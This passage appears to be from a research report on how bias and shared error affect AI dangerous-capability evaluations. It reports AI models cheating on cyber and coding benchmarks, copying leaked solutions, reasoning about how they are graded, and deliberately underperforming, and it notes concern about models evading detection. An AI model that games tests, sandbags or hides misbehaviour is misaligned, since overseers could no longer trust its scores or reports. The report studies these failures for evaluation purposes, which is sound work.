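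Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges would not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

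The correlation was higher still in Spiro (2026), *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, where three models forecast 568 real events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three overestimated how likely the events were. By the same formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome, 0 or 1, so even unrelated forecasts would have correlated errors. The models are also a few generations old.

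Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues read the judgements of 15 open-weight models from their internal activations. With one method of doing this, pairs from different families had an error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ on false claims, the rate at which both are wrong is

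p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

A lower correlation reduces only the second term, which made up about half of the total in their data. A more accurate second model can therefore help more than a less correlated one.

The average correlation between pairs of models is also a poor predictor of how often a large group will fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. All three could still be wrong together anywhere from 0% to 25% of the time. Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no method of voting or choosing among their answers could have solved those problems. This was about two and a half times as many shared failures as the pairwise correlations predicted, although the ratio is uncertain because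 17 is a small number.

Majority voting can also discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option.

Some evidence favours mixing models. Chen found that a group of models with weakly correlated errors did better than repeated answers from one model when the models were of similar quality. In Zerhoudi's data, disagreement between models was a much better warning sign than a single model's scatter for five of the six models. However, agreement did not guarantee accuracy. After Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement, 55% of the remaining comparisons with precise enough data to judge were still wrong by more than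 ten points.

To estimate what an attacker could do with a choice of models, testers can count the tasks that at least one model completes. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) gave ten models one attempt at each of 157 planning tasks. The best model completed 126, and the ten together completed 142. Some of the extra 16 may be due to luck, since the best model might have completed them on a second attempt. The 15 tasks that every model failed may have been too hard, or something in the set-up may have blocked all ten models.

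Changing the model does not correct errors in the test itself. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined the records of 494 runs on a science benchmark and found validity problems in 331 of them, mostly because the agents had found and copied the published solution. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 come from different developers, but the same exposed answers accounted for most of both models' successful runs. A tester comparing the two models would have seen scores that supported each other but were both too high.

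## How large are the biases that evaluation runs share?

Exposed answers raised scores on that science benchmark. Other shared errors lower scores, and researchers measured several errors of both kinds in 2025 and 2026. Most of these measurements come from ordinary tests of coding, mathematics and science, so the errors may be larger or smaller in dangerous-capability evaluations.

Of the biases in the table, only broken tasks and lenient graders seem roughly stable from one model to the next.

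| Source of bias | Direction | Shared by all runs on a task? | Stable from model to model? | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small token budgets, weak prompts and tools | Down | Yes | No, often larger for newer models | Differs for the new model |
| Refusals | Down | Probably | No | Differs for the new model, but follows a measured feature if testers record refusals |
| Broken tasks and test environments | Mostly down | Yes | Yes, until someone repairs them | Common cause of failure |
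| Lenient automatic graders | Up | Yes, for runs with similar solutions | Roughly | Constant |
| Exam material seen in training | Up | Probably | No | Differs for the new model |
| Exploited scoring | Up | No, only some runs | No | Differs for the new model |
| Deliberate underperformance | Down | Unknown | Probably not | Differs for the new model |

### Token budgets

A token limit can end a run before the model has finished. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in half the attempts it learned whether its answers were correct. They then compared the final scores with the same runs' scores at the usual limit.

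| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
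| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro got less than twice their usual budgets, so their small gains aren't surprising. HealthBench got 625 times its usual budget and still gained almost nothing.

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. If the ± figures are standard deviations across models, a tester who added the average gain to a new model's FrontierMath score would typically be wrong by about 11 points. Some of that variation is probably noise, since the test used only 12 problems. The two oldest models stopped improving early on FrontierMath, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets, so a correction learned from the older models would have been too small for the later ones.

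But the bias doesn't always grow with each new model. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, the oldest of five models levelled off, seemingly because it could get no further, and the newest levelled off at a high score. The three in between were still improving at 100 million tokens, so the limit probably hid more of their ability than it did for the other two.

Raising the token limit also improves results on other cyber tests. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less. On simulated networks, AISI found improvements of up to 59% when it raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

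On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so a regression could include the budget as a measured feature. But if scores keep rising with the budget, there is no single true score to correct towards, and the target has to specify a budget.

Retesting with a large token budget can be affordable. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10. At that price, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking puzzles in McFadyen and colleagues' data would cost about $3,550 per model.

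*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also compared smaller and larger budgets on the same runs. Larger budgets raised scores unevenly on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. They did not meaningfully improve scores on a test of defensive security work, where the highest-scoring model spent less than some others.

### Prompts, tools and repeated submissions

The nearly ten-point gain that UK AISI got from two weeks of work on one agent directly measures weak elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reviews other evidence and reports that, in a 2024 METR study of certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

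McFadyen and colleagues also measured the effect of letting a model submit more than one answer. The best submission outscored the first by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro the gain was 14.4 points, whereas nearly doubling the token budget had added only 0.3. A generous token budget therefore doesn't guarantee strong elicitation.

Some of this gain comes from having more chances to answer. A run counted as a success if the model submitted a correct answer at any point, even if it later replaced it with a wrong one. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last submission lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. But the effect of a larger token budget was much the same under all three scoring rules.

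Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points without it. Attackers often get this kind of feedback because they can see whether an exploit worked. A cyber test that allows only one submission may therefore underestimate what they could do with the model.

### Refusals

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gives two scores for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons. The model scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% when they counted as right. OpenAI's warning threshold is 80%, the score of an expert consensus, so the model exceeded it only when refusals counted as right.

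The gap between the scores implies that GPT-5.4 refused, or didn't fully answer, about 19% of the questions. If it had answered those as accurately as the rest, it would have scored 65/81.2, or 80%, almost exactly the threshold. This is only a rough estimate, because the questions it refused may have been harder or easier than the others.

Refusal rates can change quickly between models. OpenAI measured how often its models did not refuse harmless requests about advanced biology. The rate was 85% for GPT-5.2, 70% for GPT-5.4, 92% for GPT-5.5 and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals of dangerous requests may follow a different pattern, but a correction learned from GPT-5.4 could easily be too large for its successors.

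Open refusals appear in the transcripts, so testers can count them and report both scores, as OpenAI did. They can also test a model that refuses less. OpenAI gave METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably for this purpose. Partial or half-hearted answers that a model gives without saying it is refusing are harder to correct for.

### Broken tasks and test environments

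For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and software engineers looked for faults in the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. After the agents' review, a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken. The engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. Some tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, so they rejected correct solutions. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete solutions, a fault that the engineers found in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

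A model can still pass a broken task. The best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark. Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed broken tasks making up at least 8% of the benchmark. The pass rate alone doesn't show whether it solved those tasks properly, benefited from weak tests or had seen the solutions before.

A test that rejects correct work can affect every run of every model. This makes the bias stable, but testers would do better to repair the task than to estimate a correction for it. OpenAI replaced one of its tests of AI research ability after finding that some problems were unsolvable under the test conditions.

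The software environment around a test can also introduce errors, though *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mostly found that it made little difference. The study regraded 281 solutions that SWE-Bench Pro had accepted, this time without internet access. This changed the conditions for only 59 of them, and the grader still accepted all 59. If the cases are independent, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 5%.

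They also repeated 1,929 gradings from an archive of coding agents that modify themselves. Rebuilding the software environment changed 0.83% of the verdicts and didn't change which agent came out best.

They found a larger problem in tasks where the reference solution changes the software packages that a program uses. A grader that had only the packages needed by the reference solution rejected 6 of 15 previously accepted solutions in all three runs of each. All six passed when they had their own packages. On one task, the same fault affected solutions from three different models.

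Ding and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected trouble, so 6 in 15 doesn't indicate how common the fault is.

### Graders that accept too much

Automatic graders can also accept work that experts would reject. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes that five AI models wrote for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older software-engineering benchmark. The maintainers didn't know which changes were AI-written. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved 68% of those.

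METR divided maintainers' approval rates for AI-written changes by 68% to allow for their strictness and inconsistency. The automatic grader's scores were still 24.2 points higher than the adjusted rates on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

This gap comes closest to a constant bias that a simple shift could correct. It was 18 points for one project and 23 for another. It seemed to grow by 9.6 points a year as newer models came out, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were state of the art at release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the gap is growing.

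The opposite error, rejecting valid work, was rare on SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that the automatic grader had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found valid work on only one issue. People had already screened that benchmark to remove tests that reject valid solutions. SWE-Bench Pro has many overly strict tests, so a correction for one benchmark may not suit another.

The 24 points probably overstate the gap for attack tasks. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, which wouldn't stop an exploit from working. METR also points out that the models had no chance to revise their work after review, so the result doesn't show that they were incapable of writing acceptable code.

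### Exam material and looked-up answers

Models may have seen a benchmark's tasks or answers during training. OpenAI gives this contamination as one reason SWE-bench Verified stopped being informative, but it is hard to say how many points contamination adds to a score. Testers can avoid much of the problem by writing new questions and keeping them private.

In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on questions about published laboratory protocols, below the 80th-percentile expert score of 54%. On questions about unpublished protocols it scored 48.0%, above the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4%. If memorised protocols had greatly inflated its scores, we would expect it to do better relative to experts on the published ones. The tests differ in other ways and used different experts, so this is only weak evidence against a large effect from memorisation.

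Models with internet access can also look up answers during a test. NIST found that this kind of cheating produced the successful solution in at least 0.3% of its Cybench records and at least 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified records. On Cybench, NIST identified three cases by GPT-5, one by o3, and none by the other models it checked. The average effect was therefore tiny, and it differed between models.

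The effect can be larger when answers are easier to find. NIST cites research in which removing access to a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%.

### Exploited scoring

Newer cyber evaluations have found much more cheating. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. AISI counts any shortcut that is against the rules or outside the scope of the task as cheating. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning.

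GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs for each of the five models. If the 14.1% refers to those runs, cheating raised GPT-5.4's average success rate by at most 14.1 percentage points. The real effect was probably smaller, because some attempts to cheat may have failed and the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Because the model cheated in only some runs, part of this bias appears as scatter between runs.

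Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges with three prompts, two of which warned against cheating. They conclude that cheating inflates pass rates far beyond models' real ability. Earlier audits of the same benchmark found cheating in only 0.3% to 3.4% of records, but they covered different models and may have defined cheating differently, so it isn't clear how much of the increase is real.

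Another way to measure the bias is to fix a scoring fault and see how much the scores change. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (ddkang) reports that agents' success rates fell after the benchmark's developers fixed two scoring faults. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 are from version 1.0.

How evaluators treat cheating can greatly change a result. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time.

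| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these estimates reliable. It normally counts cheating as failure, but this underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

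In a news report on METR's preliminary results, Smith gives GPT-5.4's time horizon as 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and 13 hours if it counts as success. This choice changed the estimate by a factor of about 2 for GPT-5.4 and more than 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a correction learned from GPT-5.4 would have been little use for the newer model.

### How often models recognise tests

A model may recognise that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Testers usually measure recognition by reading the model's written reasoning, which may not show everything that affects its actions.

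Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warns that a lower figure could mean the model either recognises tests less often or mentions them less often.

OpenAI itself found a difference in the opposite direction. It measured *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. GPT-5.6 Sol did this slightly more than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests. Both findings could be right, because the tests and definitions differ. OpenAI found very little metagaming when it simulated ordinary use.

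Such reasoning doesn't always affect the result. OpenAI gives the example of a test of whether a model can write in capital letters, where it may not matter if the model thinks about the hidden tests that will check its code. The same reasoning could distort a test of programming ability. It could also raise the score if the model works out what the grader checks and does only that.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) measured reasoning and behaviour separately. In a series of training versions related to OpenAI's o3, metagaming became more common, but the models rarely recognised a test and then chose against what the grader was said to prefer. GPT-5.5 did this much more often, although it didn't reason about grading more than the later o3-related version. This increase appeared only when the researchers put the relevant information in the user's prompt. How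 much a model reasons about tests is therefore a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes.

### Does test recognition lower capability scores?

O'Brien argues in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models, when they recognise a test, can deliberately underperform and so appear less dangerous. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* provides some direct evidence for this, listing a model version that strategically underperformed and showed strong awareness of being evaluated.

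Other tests showed no such effect. When Apollo gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, its accuracy didn't fall. In another Apollo test for deliberate underperformance, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that misunderstands what a test measures would struggle to lower the right score on purpose.

AISI also searched its records of past tests, which covered many models and tasks, for overt signs of deliberate underperformance. It found none, but it did find some cases of models recognising that they were being tested and some "soft refusals". This search could miss a model that underperforms without revealing it.

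It seems that models can deliberately underperform, but that most capability scores so far show no sign of it. None of these findings gives a number of points that a tester could add to a dangerous-capability score.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR says that checking this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

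## What can be reported when verified outcomes are too few?

Seasonal forecasters and climate scientists publish uncertainty ranges even though, like testers who can verify only a handful of tasks, they have few or no outcomes to check against. A seasonal forecaster gets one winter a year to check winter forecasts, and a climate scientist projecting the temperature in 2100 will wait decades to check the projection.

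### Running today's model on past dates

A weather service that replaces its model can rebuild its training set with reforecasts, by running the new model on past dates. In *Reforecasts*, Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen did this for every day from 1979 onwards, running a 15-member ensemble of a 1998 model with a coarse grid of about 200 km. To forecast rain, they found the 75 past forecasts most similar to the current one and used the rain that fell on those dates as a new ensemble. This gave much better forecasts than the newer, finer model the US weather service was running, especially for heavy rain.

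Long records matter most for rare events. For a threshold of 2.5 mm of rain a day, three years of reforecasts did nearly as well as 24, but for 25 mm the longer record was clearly better. A single year was often too short even to estimate a temperature bias, because the estimates varied from year to year by more than the bias. This kind of matching also can never predict an event larger than any in the record.

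Reforecasts also take a lot of computing. Hamill and colleagues suggest running them at half the model's resolution and with half the ensemble members, which takes 1/32 as much computing. Sixteen years of reforecasts would then take as much as six months of the main forecast.

Reforecasting is still limited by the number of winters on record. In *Forecast Recalibration and Multimodel Combination*, Siegert and Stephenson (2019) used about 30 years of August forecasts of the December temperature in a part of the Pacific used to track El Niño. When they fitted EMOS to NASA's ensemble, the spread coefficient was practically zero. This effectively reduced EMOS to ordinary regression, which they preferred because it has one coefficient fewer. They also combined six models. Freely fitted weights ranged from −0.16 to 0.66 and gave a mean squared error of 0.330 on years left out of the fit, compared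 with 0.281 for equal weights. Pulling the weights towards a common value brought the error only slightly below that of equal weights, to 0.277.

In ten-year climate forecasts, the bias also changes as the forecast runs, which climate scientists call *drift*. *Parametric decadal climate forecast recalibration (DeFoReSt 1.0)* (Pasternack, Bhend and colleagues, 2018) extends EMOS to correct for drift by letting the shift, the slope and the spread factor vary smoothly with the forecast year and change steadily with the starting date, which takes 22 coefficients. The reforecasts, started once a year from 1961 to 2000, supply about 400 pairs of forecast and outcome, but these come from only about 50 different calendar years. For North Atlantic temperatures, the raw ensemble was badly under-dispersed, and the correction made its spread consistent with its errors. However, the corrected forecasts'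 CRPS was not significantly better than that of forecasts corrected only for drift.

### Climate models that share code and errors

Reforecasting helps little with climate projections for 2100, because the recent past contains no comparable warming to check them against. Scientists instead compare models from many research groups. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, point out that these groups share ideas, test data and even sections of code, so their models may share biases. The collection also consists of whatever models the groups had the resources to contribute, rather than a designed sample. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi model ensembles in climate science*, add that a collection of best guesses is not enough to cover the full range of uncertainty.

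Evidence shows that climate models' errors are positively correlated and that the average of the models stays biased as their number grows. This contradicts analyses that treat the truth as the centre of the models, with each model equal to the truth plus an independent error. Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, work out what that assumption would mean for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Nineteen models would give a 95% interval of 3.2 ± 0.3 °C, and scientists could make it as narrow as they liked by building more models.

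Annan and Hargreaves prefer to treat the truth as one more member of the ensemble, drawn from the same distribution as the models. Calibrated weather ensembles have this property, called exchangeability. On that assumption, the 19 models' range of 2.1 to 4.4 °C would contain the truth with probability 18/20, or 90%, by the earlier formula. Their blog post *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010) gives a 70% interval of 2.3 to 4.3 °C, far wider than ± 0.3.

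They call this assumption "still optimistic", and a bias common to all the models would violate it. One check is to treat each model in turn as the truth and predict it from the others. But Abramowitz and colleagues warn that shared biases make the models agree with one another more than with reality, so a method can pass this check and still fail on the real climate.

Both assumptions fail in the six-task example, where the band for another run contained only one verified value and the band for the centre of the runs contained none.

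### Giving related models less weight

If two models are near-copies, counting both pulls the average towards them. Annan and Hargreaves derive a weight that prevents this. Suppose the best prediction of a new model lies a fraction α of the way from the ensemble mean to its relative. Each of the two then gets the weight

1/(1 + α).

Identical copies have α = 1 and each get a weight of 0.5. For models from the same research centre, α was about 0.4, which gives a weight of about 0.7. The effect is usually small. Adding near-copies of 8 models to a set of 15 reduces its effective size only from 15 to 14.6.

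Other schemes give less weight to models with similar output. Annan and Hargreaves object that this penalises models that agree because they are all accurate. Abramowitz and colleagues found that the weights can also change with the variable, region, period and set of observations. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as saying that "no universal, robust method" for weighting is available.

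Weighting can't remove an error that every model shares, and it has no effect on repeated runs of one AI model, because they all get the same weight.

### Adding a term for the shared error

Statisticians can instead add the shared error to the equation. Rougier, in *Probabilistic Inference for Future Climate Using an Ensemble of Climate Model Evaluations*, writes the real climate y as

y = g(x*) + ε*,

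where g is the climate model, x* is the best setting of its uncertain inputs, and ε* is the *discrepancy*, the error that remains even at that setting. Leaving out ε* amounts to claiming that the model is perfect once tuned. Rougier remarks that a scientist who believed this would have no reason to improve the model any further.

Rougier, Goldstein and House (2013), in *Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles*, extend the idea to several models. They assume that the models are exchangeable with one another and that the real climate is related to each of them in the same way. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations from multiple* (2017) sets out a version with normal distributions. For a single quantity it reduces to

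Xₘ ~ N(μ, s²) and Y ~ N(μ, Δ²),

where Xₘ is the result from model m and Y is the real value. Running more models gives a better estimate of μ but leaves Δ² unchanged, so close agreement among the models can't make the projection too precise. Both of the earlier assumptions are special cases. With Δ² = s², the truth is one more member, and with Δ² = 0, it is the centre of the models. In the notation for evaluation runs, Δ² corresponds to τ².

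The difficulty is choosing Δ². The 2017 paper suggests using the spread within a family of closely related models as a lower bound. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) uses observations and model output to constrain the shared error. It acknowledges that its projections would be less certain if future changes in that error were treated as unknown. Testers face the same problem when a new AI model may have a different bias from the old ones.

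Siegert and colleagues raise a technical objection to a related model, which gives all members a common random error. Under that model, the members must be at least as strongly related to each other as to the outcome, but in the signal-to-noise paradox they appear to be less strongly related to each other than to the outcome.

### Re-running old AI models

Reforecasting doesn't transfer directly to AI, because a weather service already knows the past outcomes and needs forecasts to pair with them, while nobody knows the outcome of any task for a new AI model. For old AI models, testers already have the forecasts, which are the scores from past evaluations, and can produce outcomes by rerunning the models with today's prompts, tools and token budgets. The gap between the two scores shows how far the first evaluation fell short. McFadyen and colleagues did part of this when they gave older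 models larger token budgets.

An old model has the advantage that it can't have memorised tasks written after its training ended. Testers should keep the tasks and the grader unchanged so that the gap measures only elicitation. They also need access to the model, so the developer of a closed model has to keep a copy.

Suppose testers re-run five old models and find average shortfalls of 9, 5, 16, 12 and 23 percentage points, in order of release. The mean is 13 points. With a t-distribution adjustment for the small sample, a 90% interval for the next model's shortfall runs from −3 to 29 points. But the shortfalls seem to be growing. A straight line fitted to them predicts 23.5 points for the next model, with a 90% interval from 7 to 40. If there were no real trend, chance alone would produce an apparent trend at least this strong about one time in ten. Five models are too few to show which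 forecast to use, however many tasks each attempted.

The right target also depends on how long people will use the model. If its weights are public, attackers will be able to combine it with tools that don't exist yet, so a retest two years later is relevant. If the developer will withdraw the model within months, the same retest could overstate the danger.

### Varying the teams, tools and graders

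Testers can also detect some of the shared bias before any outcome arrives. Suppose three teams build their set-ups independently and each run the same model ten times on one task. Their average scores are 0.35, 0.42 and 0.52, and each team's runs have a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard deviation between the team averages is 0.085, while run noise alone would produce only about 0.05/√10 = 0.016. The choice of set-up clearly affects the score, and a single team could not have detected this from its own runs.

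However, testers shouldn't treat these three scores like the results of three climate models. Weak elicitation only lowers a score, so a skilled attacker could probably score higher than all three, not just near their average of 0.43. If elicitation were the only source of error, the highest score would be the best guide, provided the team repeated its runs to rule out luck. But a lenient grader or an exploited scoring fault can also produce a high score. It is therefore best to vary the graders separately, for example by having two graders assess every team's transcripts.

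Teams that use the same tools and read the same papers will still share blind spots, and AI graders can be very similar to one another. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026), sixteen AI models answered questions that had no single correct answer. On average, their answers were as diverse as those of 1.69 independent voices, compared with 1.43 for repeated runs of a single model. Using a panel of different models therefore added little diversity over re-running one model.

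*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) similarly estimates that five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. That figure probably exaggerates the shared error, because it is based on how often the models agreed, whether or not they were right. Five perfect models would also agree every time. Annan and Hargreaves make the same objection to weighting climate models by similarity.

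### Setting an allowance by judgement

All teams will share some bias, and when there are few verified outcomes, somebody has to judge how large it might be. One way is to show experts the shortfalls from past retests and ask each separately for a value that the true score has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The variation already seen between old models or between teams gives a lower bound on the allowance for shared bias, like the spread within a family of climate models.

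Expert judgement can be badly wrong, as it was about the results of the Cambridge laboratory trial. But leaving out an allowance for shared error is also a judgement, because it sets that error to zero. Rougier argues that probabilities based on expert judgement are legitimate if the scientists who state them are prepared to defend them. Thousands of hours and millions of dollars have gone into climate models and data, and Rougier thinks it reasonable to put a similar effort into judging how the two are related.

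Testers should report the run-noise interval and the allowance separately, because readers need to know what would reduce the uncertainty. Someone who saw only the total might pay for more runs, which would hardly help in the six-task example.

If underestimating a capability is the costlier error, it makes sense to base safety decisions on an upper limit. Suppose each point of underestimation costs k times as much as a point of overestimation. Raising the limit slightly adds cost if the true value is below it and saves k times as much if the true value is above it. These balance when the true value has a probability of

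k/(k + 1)

of lying below the limit. For a score of 0.35 in the six-task example, the limit is 0.59 if k = 9, 0.64 if k = 19 and 0.76 if k = 99. Testers should publish the central forecast alongside the limit. Otherwise, a cautious reader may add a second margin without realising that the figure already includes one.

If the experts can't agree on probabilities, a developer can still use *minimax regret*. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* discusses it as a way to make decisions without weighting the climate models. Regret is the extra loss from a choice compared with the best choice in the same circumstances. Suppose the true score is either 0.48 or 0.70, and strong safeguards are necessary only at 0.70. Installing the safeguards means a loss of 1 unit, and going without them when they are necessary means a loss of 10. The regret is at most 1 with the safeguards and up to 9 without them,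 so the developer should install them. This method needs no probabilities, but its result depends on the losses and on which true scores the developer considers possible.

### Is a rough correction better than none?

The main argument for a rough EMOS correction is that using the raw score also means assuming something, that the shared bias is zero. That assumption is hard to defend when all six verified values were higher than the run averages. A correction can also help without being accurate, because subtracting an estimated bias reduces the error whenever the real bias has the same sign and is more than half as large as the estimate. In the example, adding 0.13 to a score helps if the true shortfall is more than about 0.07, as it was on five of the six tasks.

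The argument against it is that readers may take a "calibrated 90% interval" to be one that has been right nine times in ten. With the small-sample adjustment, the intervals in the example contained all six verified values. But even if their true coverage were only 61%, they would contain all six about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the coverage is at least 90%, testers would need 29 independent verified values, all inside their intervals. Even then, they would not know the coverage for a new model with a different bias.

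A correction can also work on the data used to fit it and then fail elsewhere. Abramowitz and colleagues describe a test that treated each climate model in turn as the truth. Choosing among the other models by their accuracy on past average temperatures improved the projections for this century, but choosing by accuracy on past temperature trends did not.

The label can also hide choices about which tasks to verify, what counts as stronger elicitation and which old models resemble the new one. If the person making these choices works for the developer, they may have an interest in a low estimate.

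Publishing the rough correction seems better than publishing the raw score alone, because a known average bias is too useful to ignore. But until there are enough outcomes to check the coverage, it would be more honest to call the result "adjusted for past shortfalls" than "calibrated".

### A model report

Suppose a new model completes an average of 35% of the steps on a new attack task in ten runs by the first team. Experts judge that the difference between the new model's bias and the old model's has a standard deviation of 0.10. A short report could look like this.

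| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Average share of steps completed with the second team's stronger elicitation |
| Raw result | 0.35, from ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.05 |
| Run noise only | 90% interval of 0.32 to 0.38 for the long-run average in the first team's set-up |
| Adjusted for past shortfalls | 0.48, with a 90% interval of 0.33 to 0.64 if the bias is the same as for the old model |
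| Allowance for a different bias | Widens the interval to 0.26–0.71; set by expert judgement |
| Upper limit for safety decisions | 0.71, with a judged 5% chance that the true value is higher |
| Evidence for the adjustment | Six verified tasks, all from one older model; too few to confirm 90% coverage |
| Not covered | Elicitation better than the second team's, exploited scoring, and a change in refusals or deliberate underperformance larger than the experts allowed for |
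| Most useful next step | Retest the new model on two other tasks with the second team's set-up |

If the retests showed an average shortfall of 0.30 for the new model, the partial-pooling formula would give that figure 82% of the weight and the old model's 0.13 the other 18%. The correction would then be 0.27, and the forecast for this task would rise from 0.48 to 0.62.
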